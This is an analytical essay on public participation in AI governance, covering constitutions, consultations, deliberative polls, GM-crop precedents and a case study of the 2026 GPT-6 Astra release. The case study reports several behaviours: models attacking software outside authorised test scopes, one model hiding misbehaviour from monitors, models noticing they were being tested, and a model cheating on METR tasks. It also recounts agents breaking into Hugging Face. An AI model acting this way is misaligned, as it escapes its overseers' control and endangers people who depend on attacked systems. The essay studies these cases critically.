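In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit that gathers public views on AI, asked about 1,000 Americans to help draft a constitution, a list of principles for training a model. Tech Policy Press' *Let the Public Govern AI* describes the exercise, called Collective Constitutional AI, as an attempt to capture the public's collective wisdom and values. Participants voted on one another's statements and could add their own, so they had more influence over the agenda than participants in OpenAI's later consultation. Anthropic trained an experimental model on the resulting constitution. The model showed less social bias than a comparable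 one trained on the company's own principles, and did about as well in tests of language and mathematics.

Anthropic kept its own constitution rather than adopting the public one. When it released Claude 3 in March 2024, it said it had added one principle from the exercise, about respect for disability rights. The change affected a widely used product, but it was small for a project that had set out to write a whole constitution.

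OpenAI consulted the public about its Model Spec, the document that sets out how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports that the company recruited about 1,000 people who could read English and lived in 19 countries, with roughly a third of the participants in the United States. Each person reviewed between 5 and 20 prompts, which OpenAI chose as ones on which people might reasonably disagree. Participants ranked four possible answers to each prompt, explained their choices and wrote criteria of their own, but they did not review the Model Spec itself.

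OpenAI then had one of its models rank the same answers by applying the Model Spec, and found that people agreed with these rankings about 80 per cent of the time. This figure measures agreement with one model's interpretation of the Model Spec, not approval of the document itself. OpenAI acknowledges that the model's earlier training on human preferences probably influenced its interpretation. Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

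Researchers and a model turned the disagreements into proposed changes, which went to OpenAI's internal reviewers. According to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), the adopted change concerned political content for a broad audience. OpenAI did not adopt two others, on tailored political content and on erotica. One of its reasons was that participants had judged single answers without considering wider effects, such as large-scale targeted political persuasion.

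Collins and Evans could accept that reason. Whether a permissive rule would help someone manipulate millions of voters is a propositional question, and nobody can answer it by ranking four replies. But OpenAI's staff judged the danger and also decided how much of it was acceptable, and the second decision needed no technical skill. The company also never showed participants the final proposals. It could have given participants its estimate of the danger and asked whether they still wanted the change.

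Participants could criticise the answers to some extent, but they had no way to object to a private company choosing the default behaviour of a product used around the world. OpenAI itself says that no single institution should define ideal behaviour for everyone. In a later statement, *Our approach to the Model Spec*, the company says it is still investing in this kind of public feedback.

The Collective Intelligence Project now runs international consultations, called Global Dialogues, in which people use an AI-assisted interface to answer questions and give their reasons. Its staff say that one round surveyed 1,000 people from around 70 countries, an average of about 14 per country. A sample like that may reveal a worry shared by people in many countries, but it can't show what Kenyans or Peruvians want.

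The results also need careful reading, because two accounts from the Collective Intelligence Project differ. *How the World Lives with AI* reports that 58 per cent of people trust AI chatbots more than their elected representatives, and that 37 per cent agreed AI could make better decisions on their behalf than those representatives. *Democracy and AI*, the project's review of 2025, gives the figure for the question about decisions as 58 per cent. It also counts over 10,000 participants in six rounds, while *How the World Lives with AI* counts more than 6,000 in seven. Anyone quoting the 58 per cent figure should check the published data first.

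According to the review, Meta, Cohere, Taiwan's digital ministry and the British and American AI safety institutes used the findings to test their assumptions and plan evaluations. It names no decision that changed as a result. The review is the project's own assessment of its influence. The project's funders include Google's charitable arm, and its partners include OpenAI and Anthropic.

### Deliberative polls

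An ordinary poll records what people think before they have had much reason to consider a subject. In a deliberative poll, the organisers survey a sample of people and give them briefing papers. The participants then discuss the issue in small groups, question experts, and take the survey again. A control group answers the same survey questions without joining the discussions, which helps to separate the effect of the discussion from the effect of news during the same period.

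Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab has run several public deliberations on AI. In November 2025 it brought together 503 people in India and the United States to discuss AI agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf. The companies involved included Meta, Cohere, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft. An earlier deliberation for Meta, on generative AI, had 1,545 participants, according to Stanford CDDRL's *Science and Technology*.

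According to Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents*, the two guiding questions were how people should use AI agents and where users see the most value in them. A participant could answer the first with "hardly at all", but the second assumes that agents have value. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Industry-Wide Deliberative Forum Invites Public to Weigh In* said the public would discuss questions "the AI industry is considering". These questions pass Collins and Evans's test fairly well, because people know what they would want an agent to do for them, but they do worse by Wynne and Jasanoff's, because the companies had decided what was worth discussing.

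In announcing the results, the organisers at the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab referred to companies "developing products that are responsive to public opinion". A company could do that without accepting any limit on what it builds. The lab expected more companies to join its 2026 forum.

In October 2025 the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab asked people about a law instead of a product. The lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes how 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado discussed the proposals in Colorado's AI Act, which regulates algorithms that make predictions and decisions about people. The law gave participants something more definite to reject. The small numbers are a weakness, since a result from 52 people has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points even if they are a random sample. The discussion left out generative AI because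 the proposals didn't cover it, so it didn't address the concerns of anyone worried mainly about chatbots.

Colorado passed the act in 2024, before the deliberation. Its legislators may use the results if they revise the law, but they don't have to.

### Citizens' assemblies and their predecessors

Members of a citizens' assembly write their own recommendations, so they can raise issues that no questionnaire included. Belgium held one on AI in early 2024, during its presidency of the Council of the European Union. Sixty people drawn by lot met over several weekends. Negotiators had reached a deal on the EU's AI Act the previous December, so the assembly came too late to influence the Act's main decisions.

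Efforts to gather public views have a longer record on genetically modified crops than on AI. In the 1990s several European countries held consensus conferences, in which a small panel of citizens questioned experts and wrote a report. Levidow (2007) examined some of these conferences in *Contesting Lay/Expert Boundaries* and concluded that their organisers had repeatedly narrowed what the panels could say.

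In Britain in 1994, the panel wanted to know who controlled the technology. The organisers told its members to write a single report with no minority views, and that report reduced the question of control largely to recommendations on safety and patents. In France in 1998, the panel asked for a citizens' commission inside the government's scientific advisory committee, but the parliamentary office that ran the conference recommended a separate commission. Collins and Evans would probably side with the office, because they think citizens without relevant experience should not judge technical evidence. Wynne would side with the panel, because he thinks a scientific committee also decides which factors matter, and citizens on a separate commission can't influence that decision.

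The panels still had some effect. British environment officials found the 1994 report useful in defending their rules against companies and ministries that wanted weaker ones. The French panel supported stricter procedures that not everyone in the government had accepted, and ministers announced measures along those lines in June 1998. Levidow complains that none of this made governments answer for their decision to promote the crops. An assembly on AI might likewise lead to better labels on chatbots without discussing whether schools need chatbots.

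### GM Nation? and who counts as the public

In 2003 the British government sponsored a public debate on GM crops called "GM Nation?". Anyone could attend its roughly 670 meetings. A panel of experts reviewed the science and a government department studied the costs and benefits, so the official plan kept the public's concerns separate from both.

Most people who came to the meetings were sceptical of the crops or hostile to them, and an industry coalition complained that activists had hijacked the debate. The organisers had anticipated this problem and had also recruited 77 people who matched certain demographic criteria for discussion groups, screening the candidates to keep activists out.

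Evans and Plows, in *Discriminating Citizens*, defend this kind of selection. They argue that the 77 represented the public better than the 16,000 people who, by their count, went to the meetings. In their view, people who have studied an issue for years are either experts or committed to a side, so they can't speak for the majority, who are neither. Evans and Plows want small, representative juries to hear witnesses from all sides and say what should be done, without trying to settle the scientific dispute. If the government then did something else, it and everyone else would at least know that informed citizens had preferred a different course.

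Levidow thinks the screening reversed the meaning of "grass roots". The phrase usually refers to local people who organise themselves, but here it came to mean people who were inactive and uninformed.

The results partly support both sides. As the 77 learned more, they became more sceptical and cautious about GM crops, though they stayed less hostile than the people at the open meetings. The meetings therefore exaggerated the strength of public opposition, but the industry was wrong if it thought that better-informed citizens would come to support the crops. A representative group gives a better estimate of how widely people hold a view, but organisers are more likely to learn what they have overlooked from an open meeting, because the people who have thought about the issue longest are the most likely to notice.

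The organisers also tried to control what people discussed. The debate took place soon after the invasion of Iraq, and some participants compared the government's assurances about GM crops with its claims about Iraqi weapons. The chair tried to bring them back to the subject. But they were asking whether the government told the truth when it wanted something, which is relevant to how far to trust its assurances about crops.

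Levidow attended a Royal Society meeting that formed part of the science review. Speakers could say that GM crops would help solve problems such as feeding the world, but the chair cut off people who questioned this, on the grounds that they were going beyond science. If the topic lay outside science, the chair should have stopped both sides.

The organisers' worst decision was to remove the names of the people and organisations that held the opposing views on GM crops in the discussion groups' workbook. A participant with no training in genetics can't check a claim about gene flow, but can ask whether the person making it sells seed. Without the names, participants couldn't exercise this kind of discrimination and had to judge the science unaided. The workbook was no better by Wynne's standard, because it hid the institutions whose trustworthiness was part of the dispute.

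In March 2004 the government said it opposed growing GM beet and oilseed rape, after its farm trials showed that the way farmers managed these crops harmed wildlife. It approved a GM maize with conditions, but the manufacturer then abandoned the crop.

### Protest and refusal

People who think an official exercise asks the wrong question can leave it. In the early 1990s, environmental groups walked out of a German assessment of herbicide-resistant crops. They wanted to compare the crops with other ways of farming, while the organisers wanted to assess the risks of the crops themselves. Volunteers also couldn't manage the volume of expert reports, and one told the journalist Daniel Charles that he hadn't known you could "destroy participation by throwing paper on top of people".

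The coordinator, Wolfgang van den Daele, replied that groups which claim scientific support for their position must accept scientific judgement on factual matters. He suspected that their real objection was political and that they found it hard to say so. He was right that a group shouldn't drop a claim about risk only when the evidence turns against it. But the groups could consistently accept his evidence about the crops and still think that Germany should have been comparing several kinds of farming. Levidow adds that the organisers drew the line between facts and politics much more clearly after the walkout than before it.

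Protesters sometimes know a good deal about the science. Evans and Plows interviewed activists in the north-east of England who opposed a new genetics centre in Newcastle. Members of the group wrote each other introductory essays, one of them by a doctor, and later held a two-day event with other campaigners. Another activist worked as a life model and heard news from retired laboratory heads who had taken up drawing. Evans and Plows would let people like these into the technical phase as experts. They add that the activists would then look like another expert group with its own interests and could no longer claim to speak for ordinary citizens.

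Data centres are a part of AI that people can oppose where they live. A 2026 survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 49 per cent of Americans opposed new data centres in their area and 21 per cent supported them. Opponents may dislike the noise, fear higher electricity bills or object to AI altogether, and these percentages don't separate those reasons. A local planning hearing usually deals with the site, so a resident who objects to AI has to talk about water or traffic instead, much as critics of GM crops had to present every objection as one about safety.

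Refusal gives participants full control of the question, but it represents only the people who refuse. A well-organised town may keep a data centre out, and the company may then build it in a poorer town where fewer people have the time to attend hearings. The AI employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" also wrote their own question, but they are not a representative sample of the public.

### The charge of participation-washing

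Critics use the term "participation-washing" for consultation that makes an organisation look democratic while leaving its decisions unchanged. Mona Sloane and colleagues warned of it early, in their 2020 paper *Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*. A technical paper by Malkin and Alnemr, which The Living Library summarises in *Big Tech driven deliberative projects*, looks at who commissioned these projects, their remit and what came of them. These are worth checking because a company can choose participants fairly and treat them well while keeping every important matter off the agenda.

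Among the organisers, the Collective Intelligence Project replies that without some alternative, the private defaults of AI companies become rules for the whole world. OpenAI calls its consultation an early experiment, lists legitimacy among its limitations and has published the participants' responses for others to analyse. Levidow, a critic of these exercises, warns against blaming a government merely because it didn't promise to obey a panel. That complaint assumes a simple kind of direct democracy, but governments also answer to parliaments.

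The first reply shows that a consultation can be better than nothing, but not that the company can call the result public consent. Whether a consultation becomes participation-washing depends largely on what the organiser claims afterwards. OpenAI asked how its models should answer certain prompts, and explained why it rejected some changes. It can fairly say that the public helped to revise its guidelines. It would be participation-washing if OpenAI cited the same thousand people as support for releasing a more powerful model, because nobody asked them about that.

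The charge fits GM Nation? better. The government promised to take public opinion into account "as far as possible", but as Evans and Plows point out, a crop could legally be banned only on scientific evidence. People who opposed GM crops because of the power of seed companies could say so at a meeting, but their objection could not have led to a ban. The organisers should have told people that before they attended.

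A company or government could protect itself from the charge by announcing in advance which decisions are still open, who will make them and by what date it will reply. It should also let participants see the final proposals and publish their objections, which would be little burden if it meant to listen.

### What lay people judge well, and badly

People without specialist knowledge can say what they value, and they sometimes agree more than their politicians do. The Collective Intelligence Project asked roughly 1,000 American liberals, moderates and conservatives what would make an AI system politically biased. The participants produced 400 test prompts and 107 criteria, with a reported consensus of over 70 per cent across the political groups. Computer scientists have no special authority on what counts as fair treatment of conservatives, but once people have agreed on the criteria, testing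 whether a model meets them is technical work.

Lay people can also judge whether a risk is acceptable, provided someone tells them what the risk is. In its review of the Global Dialogues, the Collective Intelligence Project reports that 28 per cent of people would want an AI system to overrule existing rules or authorities if it calculated that a different course was better. The question has the right form, because respondents were given a factual assumption and asked what should follow. But its wording is careless, because the system's calculations could be wrong and respondents may have guessed differently about how often that would happen.

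People notice harms that developers overlook, especially in places far from where the developers work. Before Sri Lanka's local elections in 2025, the Collective Intelligence Project and local groups tested AI models on practical questions voters might ask. Most models gave generic and irrelevant replies, often even when the question included local details. An engineer in California could have run the same test, but would have needed someone in Sri Lanka to say what voters wanted to know.

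The Dialogues also found that 13.7 per cent of people said someone they knew had had deeply concerning or reality-distorting experiences with AI. This is a good reason for psychiatrists to investigate, but it doesn't show how common such experiences are, because several respondents may have had the same person in mind and none had to make a diagnosis.

Public distrust of AI companies often has good grounds. In the Dialogues, 55 per cent of people trusted AI chatbots but only about 34 per cent trusted the companies that make them. Many experts share Americans' doubts about these companies, so those doubts can't be explained by ignorance. In Pew's 2024 survey, 60 per cent of experts at universities and 39 per cent of those at private companies had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly.

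The finding that 55 per cent of people trust chatbots can't settle whether chatbots deserve that trust, which depends partly on how often they are wrong, and that has to be measured. The public's underestimate of AI's progress suggests that lay people are also poor at forecasting it. Similar questions can produce very different answers, like the 58 and 37 per cent in the Collective Intelligence Project's index report, and a politician could quote whichever figure was more useful.

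Another weakness lies more in the exercises than in the participants. OpenAI admits that its participants could judge erotica without having to think about children's safety. Most people asked in this way will want both freedom and protection, and a company can then choose between them and say that the public agreed. Asking participants about the trade-off directly would be better. For example, the people who test a chatbot's filter could report that a stricter setting would stop nine out of ten dangerous requests that now get through, but would also refuse one harmless medical question in fifty. Participants could say whether they would accept that without knowing how the filter works, and nurses and patients might point out which medical questions are too important to refuse.

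## A worked case: the release of GPT-6 Astra

On 3 September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, a model it described as able to break into well-protected computer systems without human guidance. OpenAI published much of its evidence and a government institute tested the model separately, so outsiders can see fairly well which parts of the decision to release it rested on tests.

### From "cannot rule out" to release

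OpenAI judges its models by rules it wrote itself, the Preparedness Framework, which sets thresholds of dangerous capability. The highest is "Critical". In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened (specially protected) critical systems without human help. It is also Critical if it can devise a new kind of attack on hardened targets and carry it out from start to finish, given only a general goal.

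On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said the company could not rule out that Astra met this definition. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that fell short of new security rules, and promised to let government agencies and safety organisations test the model. Other OpenAI agents had broken into Hugging Face a few weeks earlier. By 1 September the company had decided that Astra did meet the threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced this decision and the company's belief that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". OpenAI released Astra two days later. At first only a small group of testers could use it for advanced cybersecurity work, and OpenAI planned to extend this access to vetted defenders through its Daybreak Blue programme.

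Most of the evidence is in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The company's security experts had Astra attack a widely used browser and an operating system without hints, and it broke into both. It first broke into a version of the browser that lacked some of the usual protections, then into the official version after another 12 hours. Irregular, an outside security laboratory, gave Astra 226 challenges in finding and exploiting flaws. Astra solved 86, while OpenAI's earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 34. Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

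The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested whether Astra would stay within the limits of a task. In simulated security exercises, Astra attacked software outside the exercise in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for Sol and none for the older GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). AISI had switched off the filters that normally block such activity, and the tests involved no real systems. Astra may also have acted differently because it noticed signs of a simulation. AISI still thought the model might attempt such attacks outside a simulation.

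AISI published a further result on 1 December. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had spent five months building a simulated company network and had predicted that no model released in 2026 would defeat it. GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra both took control of the network in every run they completed, while Sol failed every time. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports three important caveats: AISI had again disabled the models' safeguards, no security staff were watching the network, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended.

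### Eight questions in one decision

| Question | Type | Relevant experts | How settled by December 2026 | Who in fact decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What can the model do? | Technical | Security researchers and independent evaluators | Largely settled for undefended test systems, open for networks with alert staff | OpenAI made the official finding, and outsiders tested the model too |
| Will the safeguards hold? | Technical | Red-teamers, alignment researchers and monitoring engineers | Open, with tests pointing in different directions | OpenAI |
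| Where should the threshold be? | Both | Security specialists, on what an attacker could do at each level | Tests alone can't settle it | OpenAI, in its own framework |
| How much risk is acceptable? | Political | None, though experts can estimate the risk | Unsettled | OpenAI's leadership |
| Who bears the risk? | Mostly technical, but whether it is fair is political | Infrastructure engineers, open-source maintainers and hospital IT staff | Known only in outline | OpenAI, by choosing which disasters to plan for |
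| Who gets the strongest functions? | Political, with technical parts | Defenders who know which tools they need | The effect on some defensive tasks is measured, the fairness is disputed | OpenAI |
| Which benefits count? | Political | Security staff and economists, on how large each benefit is | Partly measured for security work | OpenAI |
| Who may stop a release? | Political | Lawyers, on who has the power now | Unsettled | OpenAI's leadership |

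OpenAI's finding about Astra's abilities has held up well. In AISI's December test, the models received only an objective and worked out the attacks themselves, which closely fits the second half of the Critical definition. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which helped review the simulated network, called the result a significant step up. It also warned, as Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports, that the test doesn't prove AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. This is Golem science in Collins and Evans's sense, and repeating the test with defenders on duty could answer much of what remains uncertain.

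The safeguards are harder to judge because the test results conflict. In one OpenAI exercise, which offered the model a forbidden shortcut, Sol mounted a substantial attack on it in 55.4 per cent of runs and Astra never did. OpenAI also replayed more than 54,000 real coding tasks, in which Astra triggered 34 serious warnings and Sol 73. The company concluded from this that Astra was better at staying within its authorised scope. In AISI's exercises, however, Astra left the permitted area far more often than Sol.

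Both results could be right, because a model may behave well in one situation and badly in another. Small changes to AISI's instructions made a large difference. The system card reports 60 attacks in 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention the internet, and 2 in 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. Sixty in 499 is about 12 per cent, so AISI's later figure of 29.2 per cent presumably comes from a different set of runs. Apollo Research had three days to look for deception and found little. But Astra often wrote in its reasoning that it was probably being tested, so Apollo didn't treat the low rates as substantial evidence either way.

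OpenAI's monitors are supposed to catch misbehaviour that the model's training fails to prevent. But in the company's own tests, Astra could sometimes hide misbehaviour from the monitors when testers told it to, and was better at this than Sol. In September, a specialist could honestly have said that the safeguards were stronger than before, and that nobody knew how they would perform against every attacker or against Astra itself.

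In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI said that the remaining risk was small enough, but didn't say how large it was or what level would have stopped the release. The word "sufficiently" expresses a judgment about how much risk is acceptable, which goes beyond reporting test results. By OpenAI's account, an internal Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation and the company's leadership decided. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* says the group is made up of OpenAI leaders.

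Every setting of the safeguards also has a drawback. SecureBio tested a version of Astra with its biological safeguards on. This version refused 82.9 per cent of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2 per cent for Sol, but it also blocked nearly 5 per cent of harmless requests, up from 1 per cent. OpenAI could put a trade-off like this to the public.

In cybersecurity, the burden falls mainly on defenders, who sometimes need a working demonstration that someone could exploit a flaw so that they know what to repair first. Astra completed 2.4 per cent of the test tasks that required one with its standard safeguards, and 92 per cent with Daybreak Blue access. A bank with a security department can apply for that access and will probably get it. A small charity faces the same criminals but may not know that the programme exists. OpenAI had a good reason to be careful,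 since a demonstration that helps a defender can also help a thief, but its decision about whom to trust first also determined who would be protected first.

### A measurement with three answers

METR's attempt to measure GPT-5.6 Sol suggests that capability questions involve value choices even when competent people do the testing.

METR measures a model's "50 per cent time horizon", the length of task that the model completes half the time. The length is the time a skilled person would need. As eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out, this is different from how long the model can keep running. When METR (2026) tested Sol in June, the model tried to cheat on many of the tasks, and the estimate depended on what METR did with those attempts:

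| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard rule) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | about 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | beyond the range METR trusts |

METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. The lowest would make Sol roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* calculates that, on the highest figure, Sol could do nearly seven weeks of a person's full-time work.

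Much of the choice between them is technical. Somebody has to read the record of each attempt and work out whether the model did the task or got round it. A statistician can explain that the middle figure is so uncertain because leaving out the cheating removed all the data for several of the long tasks, which reveal the most about a long time horizon. The highest figure is also open to a good technical objection, which is that a model that fools the scoring program has shown some skill but hasn't shown that it could have done seven weeks of work.

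Whether to count cheating as failure depends on what the measurement is for. An employer who wants reliable software should count it as failure, because a model that cheats hasn't produced that software. Someone who fears that a model will pursue a goal by forbidden means has more reason to care about the attempts in which it cheats. METR's standard rule marks those attempts as failures, so a model that cheats more looks less capable, which is a drawback in a safety test.

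Suppose a government required an outside audit of any model with a time horizon above 50 hours. Sol would not need an audit under METR's standard rule, but would under either of the others. Lawmakers would have to decide which is worse, auditing a harmless model or missing a dangerous one. METR's staff could say how likely each mistake was. Citizens could take part through their representatives, without voting on scoring rules. The representatives could state which mistake they most want to avoid, and the evaluators could then choose the rule that suits that aim before seeing the results.

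METR's standard rule, unlike the alternatives, existed before Sol did, so nobody can fairly accuse METR of picking the figure it liked. METR was also right to publish all three figures, because a reader who saw only "11.3 hours" would not have known that a choice was involved.

### Who decides what counts as "Critical"?

Thresholds raise the same problem, because someone has to choose the numbers or words that define them. OpenAI's biology tests are the clearest example, since their thresholds are numbers.

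For a set of questions about problems in virology laboratories, OpenAI set the threshold at 31 per cent, roughly the score that the best fifth of human virologists reach. Astra scored about 56 per cent, so the exact threshold made no difference. On another set, which tests practical knowledge that people usually pick up only by doing the work, the threshold was 80 per cent and Astra scored 63 per cent. But Astra had refused to answer many questions, and its score rose to 90 per cent when OpenAI counted refusals as correct. Whether Astra passed the threshold therefore depended on how OpenAI scored refusals. OpenAI took the cautious reading and treated Astra as "High" in biology, the level below Critical.

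OpenAI said that it was difficult to set thresholds for some of its tests of Critical ability in biology, and that it relied on internal discussions and a survey of 14 outside experts. In one of these tests, a model predicts how small changes affect a protein. The threshold is 0.60, where 1 is a perfect prediction, and Astra scored 0.40.

Fourteen experts may be enough to judge what a model that scored 0.60 could help a skilled biologist do. That is a question about biology, and a larger panel could check their answer. But they can't use the same method to decide how much help is too much. A country with good hospitals and vaccine stocks might reasonably allow more help than a country without them. If OpenAI had published what its experts expected at scores of 0.40, 0.60 and 0.80, someone else could have chosen among those scores.

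The wording of the cyber threshold also needs interpreting. OpenAI's experts reported successful attacks on a hardened browser and operating system, while Irregular saw none on a fully hardened target. These findings conflict only if both groups meant the same thing by "hardened". The definition also refers to "many" systems without saying how many. OpenAI could have used these ambiguities to argue that Astra fell short of Critical. To its credit, it concluded that Astra reached Critical, although the finding delayed its product.

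How a model is handled after it crosses the Critical threshold may matter more than where the threshold is set. Under the framework, a Critical model needs safeguards during development as well as before release, but OpenAI may still release it once it judges the risk "sufficiently minimized". Another organisation could agree from the same evidence that Astra was Critical and conclude that nobody should sell it. More testing wouldn't end that disagreement, because both would already agree about what Astra can do.

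### Where the three critics would find fault

Collins and Evans, Wynne and Jasanoff made their arguments before Astra existed, so the objections below are inferences from their texts.

Collins and Evans would probably approve of how OpenAI tested Astra's abilities. The testers had the right skills, some came from outside the company, and OpenAI published unfavourable findings. Collins and Evans would object to the step from those findings to the release, because OpenAI announced a political judgement about acceptable risk together with a technical one about capability. Under their division between technical and political questions, the testers had authority only over the estimate of capability.

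They might also object to how OpenAI summarised the evidence, given their rule against misstating what experts think. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the short account most people would read, says that Astra was better than Sol at staying within its authorised scope. It doesn't mention the attacks in AISI's simulations, which only the full system card describes. On 9 September, six days after the release, OpenAI expanded the card's account of its limitations, stressing that the lack of failures in its tests did not show that the model was reliable elsewhere. The omission is much less serious than Mbeki's invented controversy, since anyone could read the card. But a panel like the Owls would have put AISI's result next to OpenAI's in the summary.

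Wynne would start before the question of whether the safeguards were strong enough. By the time OpenAI asked it, the model already existed and the company intended to sell it. Someone who thought that no private company should build such a tool had no chance to say so, and a better filter would not have addressed that objection. None of OpenAI's public consultations had asked about it.

He would also expect people to judge the company along with the model. OpenAI had lost control of its agents in July, and in September it asked everyone to trust its judgement about a more capable model. OpenAI answered that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the July break-in, citing tests it ran afterwards. Outsiders could check that factual claim, so a regulator who wanted to address the distrust could start there.

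Jasanoff would probably look at the disasters OpenAI planned for. The system card names three in cybersecurity: a self-spreading attack on widely used software, the disruption of critical infrastructure such as industrial control systems, and an intrusion into international finance costing billions of dollars. These scenarios serve the same purpose as the "maximally-exposed person" in her study of air pollution. Because they are all very large, safeguards designed around them may do less for people with smaller losses.

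Volunteers who maintain open-source software are a good example. They were the simulated victims in AISI's exercises, and *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, by the security company Socket, calls the evaluation especially relevant to them. A scenario measured in billions will not include a volunteer who loses a month repairing a damaged project. People who depend on public services are also exposed. In late November a cyberattack on Britain's Department for Work and Pensions left millions of benefit claimants without many of its online services, which were still down on the fifth day, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. The government had not said who was responsible, so the attack is no evidence about Astra, but it does show that people can suffer from a cyberattack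 without ever having used AI or been asked about it.

Of these objections, Jasanoff's would have been easiest to act on in August. OpenAI consulted 25 scientific and biosecurity leaders at a two-day workshop about future biological threats. It could have held a similar meeting with open-source maintainers, small hospitals and benefit offices, asked what an attack would do to them, and given the answers to the engineers designing the safeguards. Collins and Evans would welcome that too, and it could have been done without delaying the release much.

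### The model that OpenAI held back

Later in September OpenAI shelved the release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* also links the decision to the worry that existing protections might not be enough for future models.

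People who thought the first release reckless may take this as a sign that the system works. It is some evidence that OpenAI's tests can stop a product, and the company deserves some credit for giving up a launch for safety reasons. The reported reason is also technical, based on what the model did in tests. But AISI had found that GPT-6 Astra sometimes left its authorised scope too, and OpenAI released that model. With the later model, the company decided that the behaviour had become too frequent or too serious. Without knowing how the two models compared on the same tests, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI applied one standard to different results or changed its standard after a bad month.

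The reports don't say who decided to hold back GPT-6.1. If OpenAI followed the procedure it described for GPT-6 Astra, the same leaders probably reached opposite conclusions about the two models within a month. A good outcome would not make their position easier to defend on Collins and Evans's terms. They have a right to run their company and may know more about the model than anyone else, but neither gives them a mandate to decide how much risk hospitals and benefit claimants should bear. Someone who welcomed the decision had no more influence over it than someone who needed the model for work.

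The pause in the series was also short. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, about two weeks before AISI announced that the model had defeated the simulated network. OpenAI replied that AISI had tested an earlier version, and that the released model had stricter safeguards and extra checks on who could use its riskier abilities. That may be true, and AISI could test it by repeating the exercise with the safeguards switched on.

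TRT Haber reports that the British prime minister had seen AISI's findings when he said, the day before they were published, that it was time to draw a clear line to keep people in control of AI. If his government draws one, it will need AISI to determine which models fall on which side. The government will also have to choose where the line goes, and voters can remove the government if they think it chose badly.
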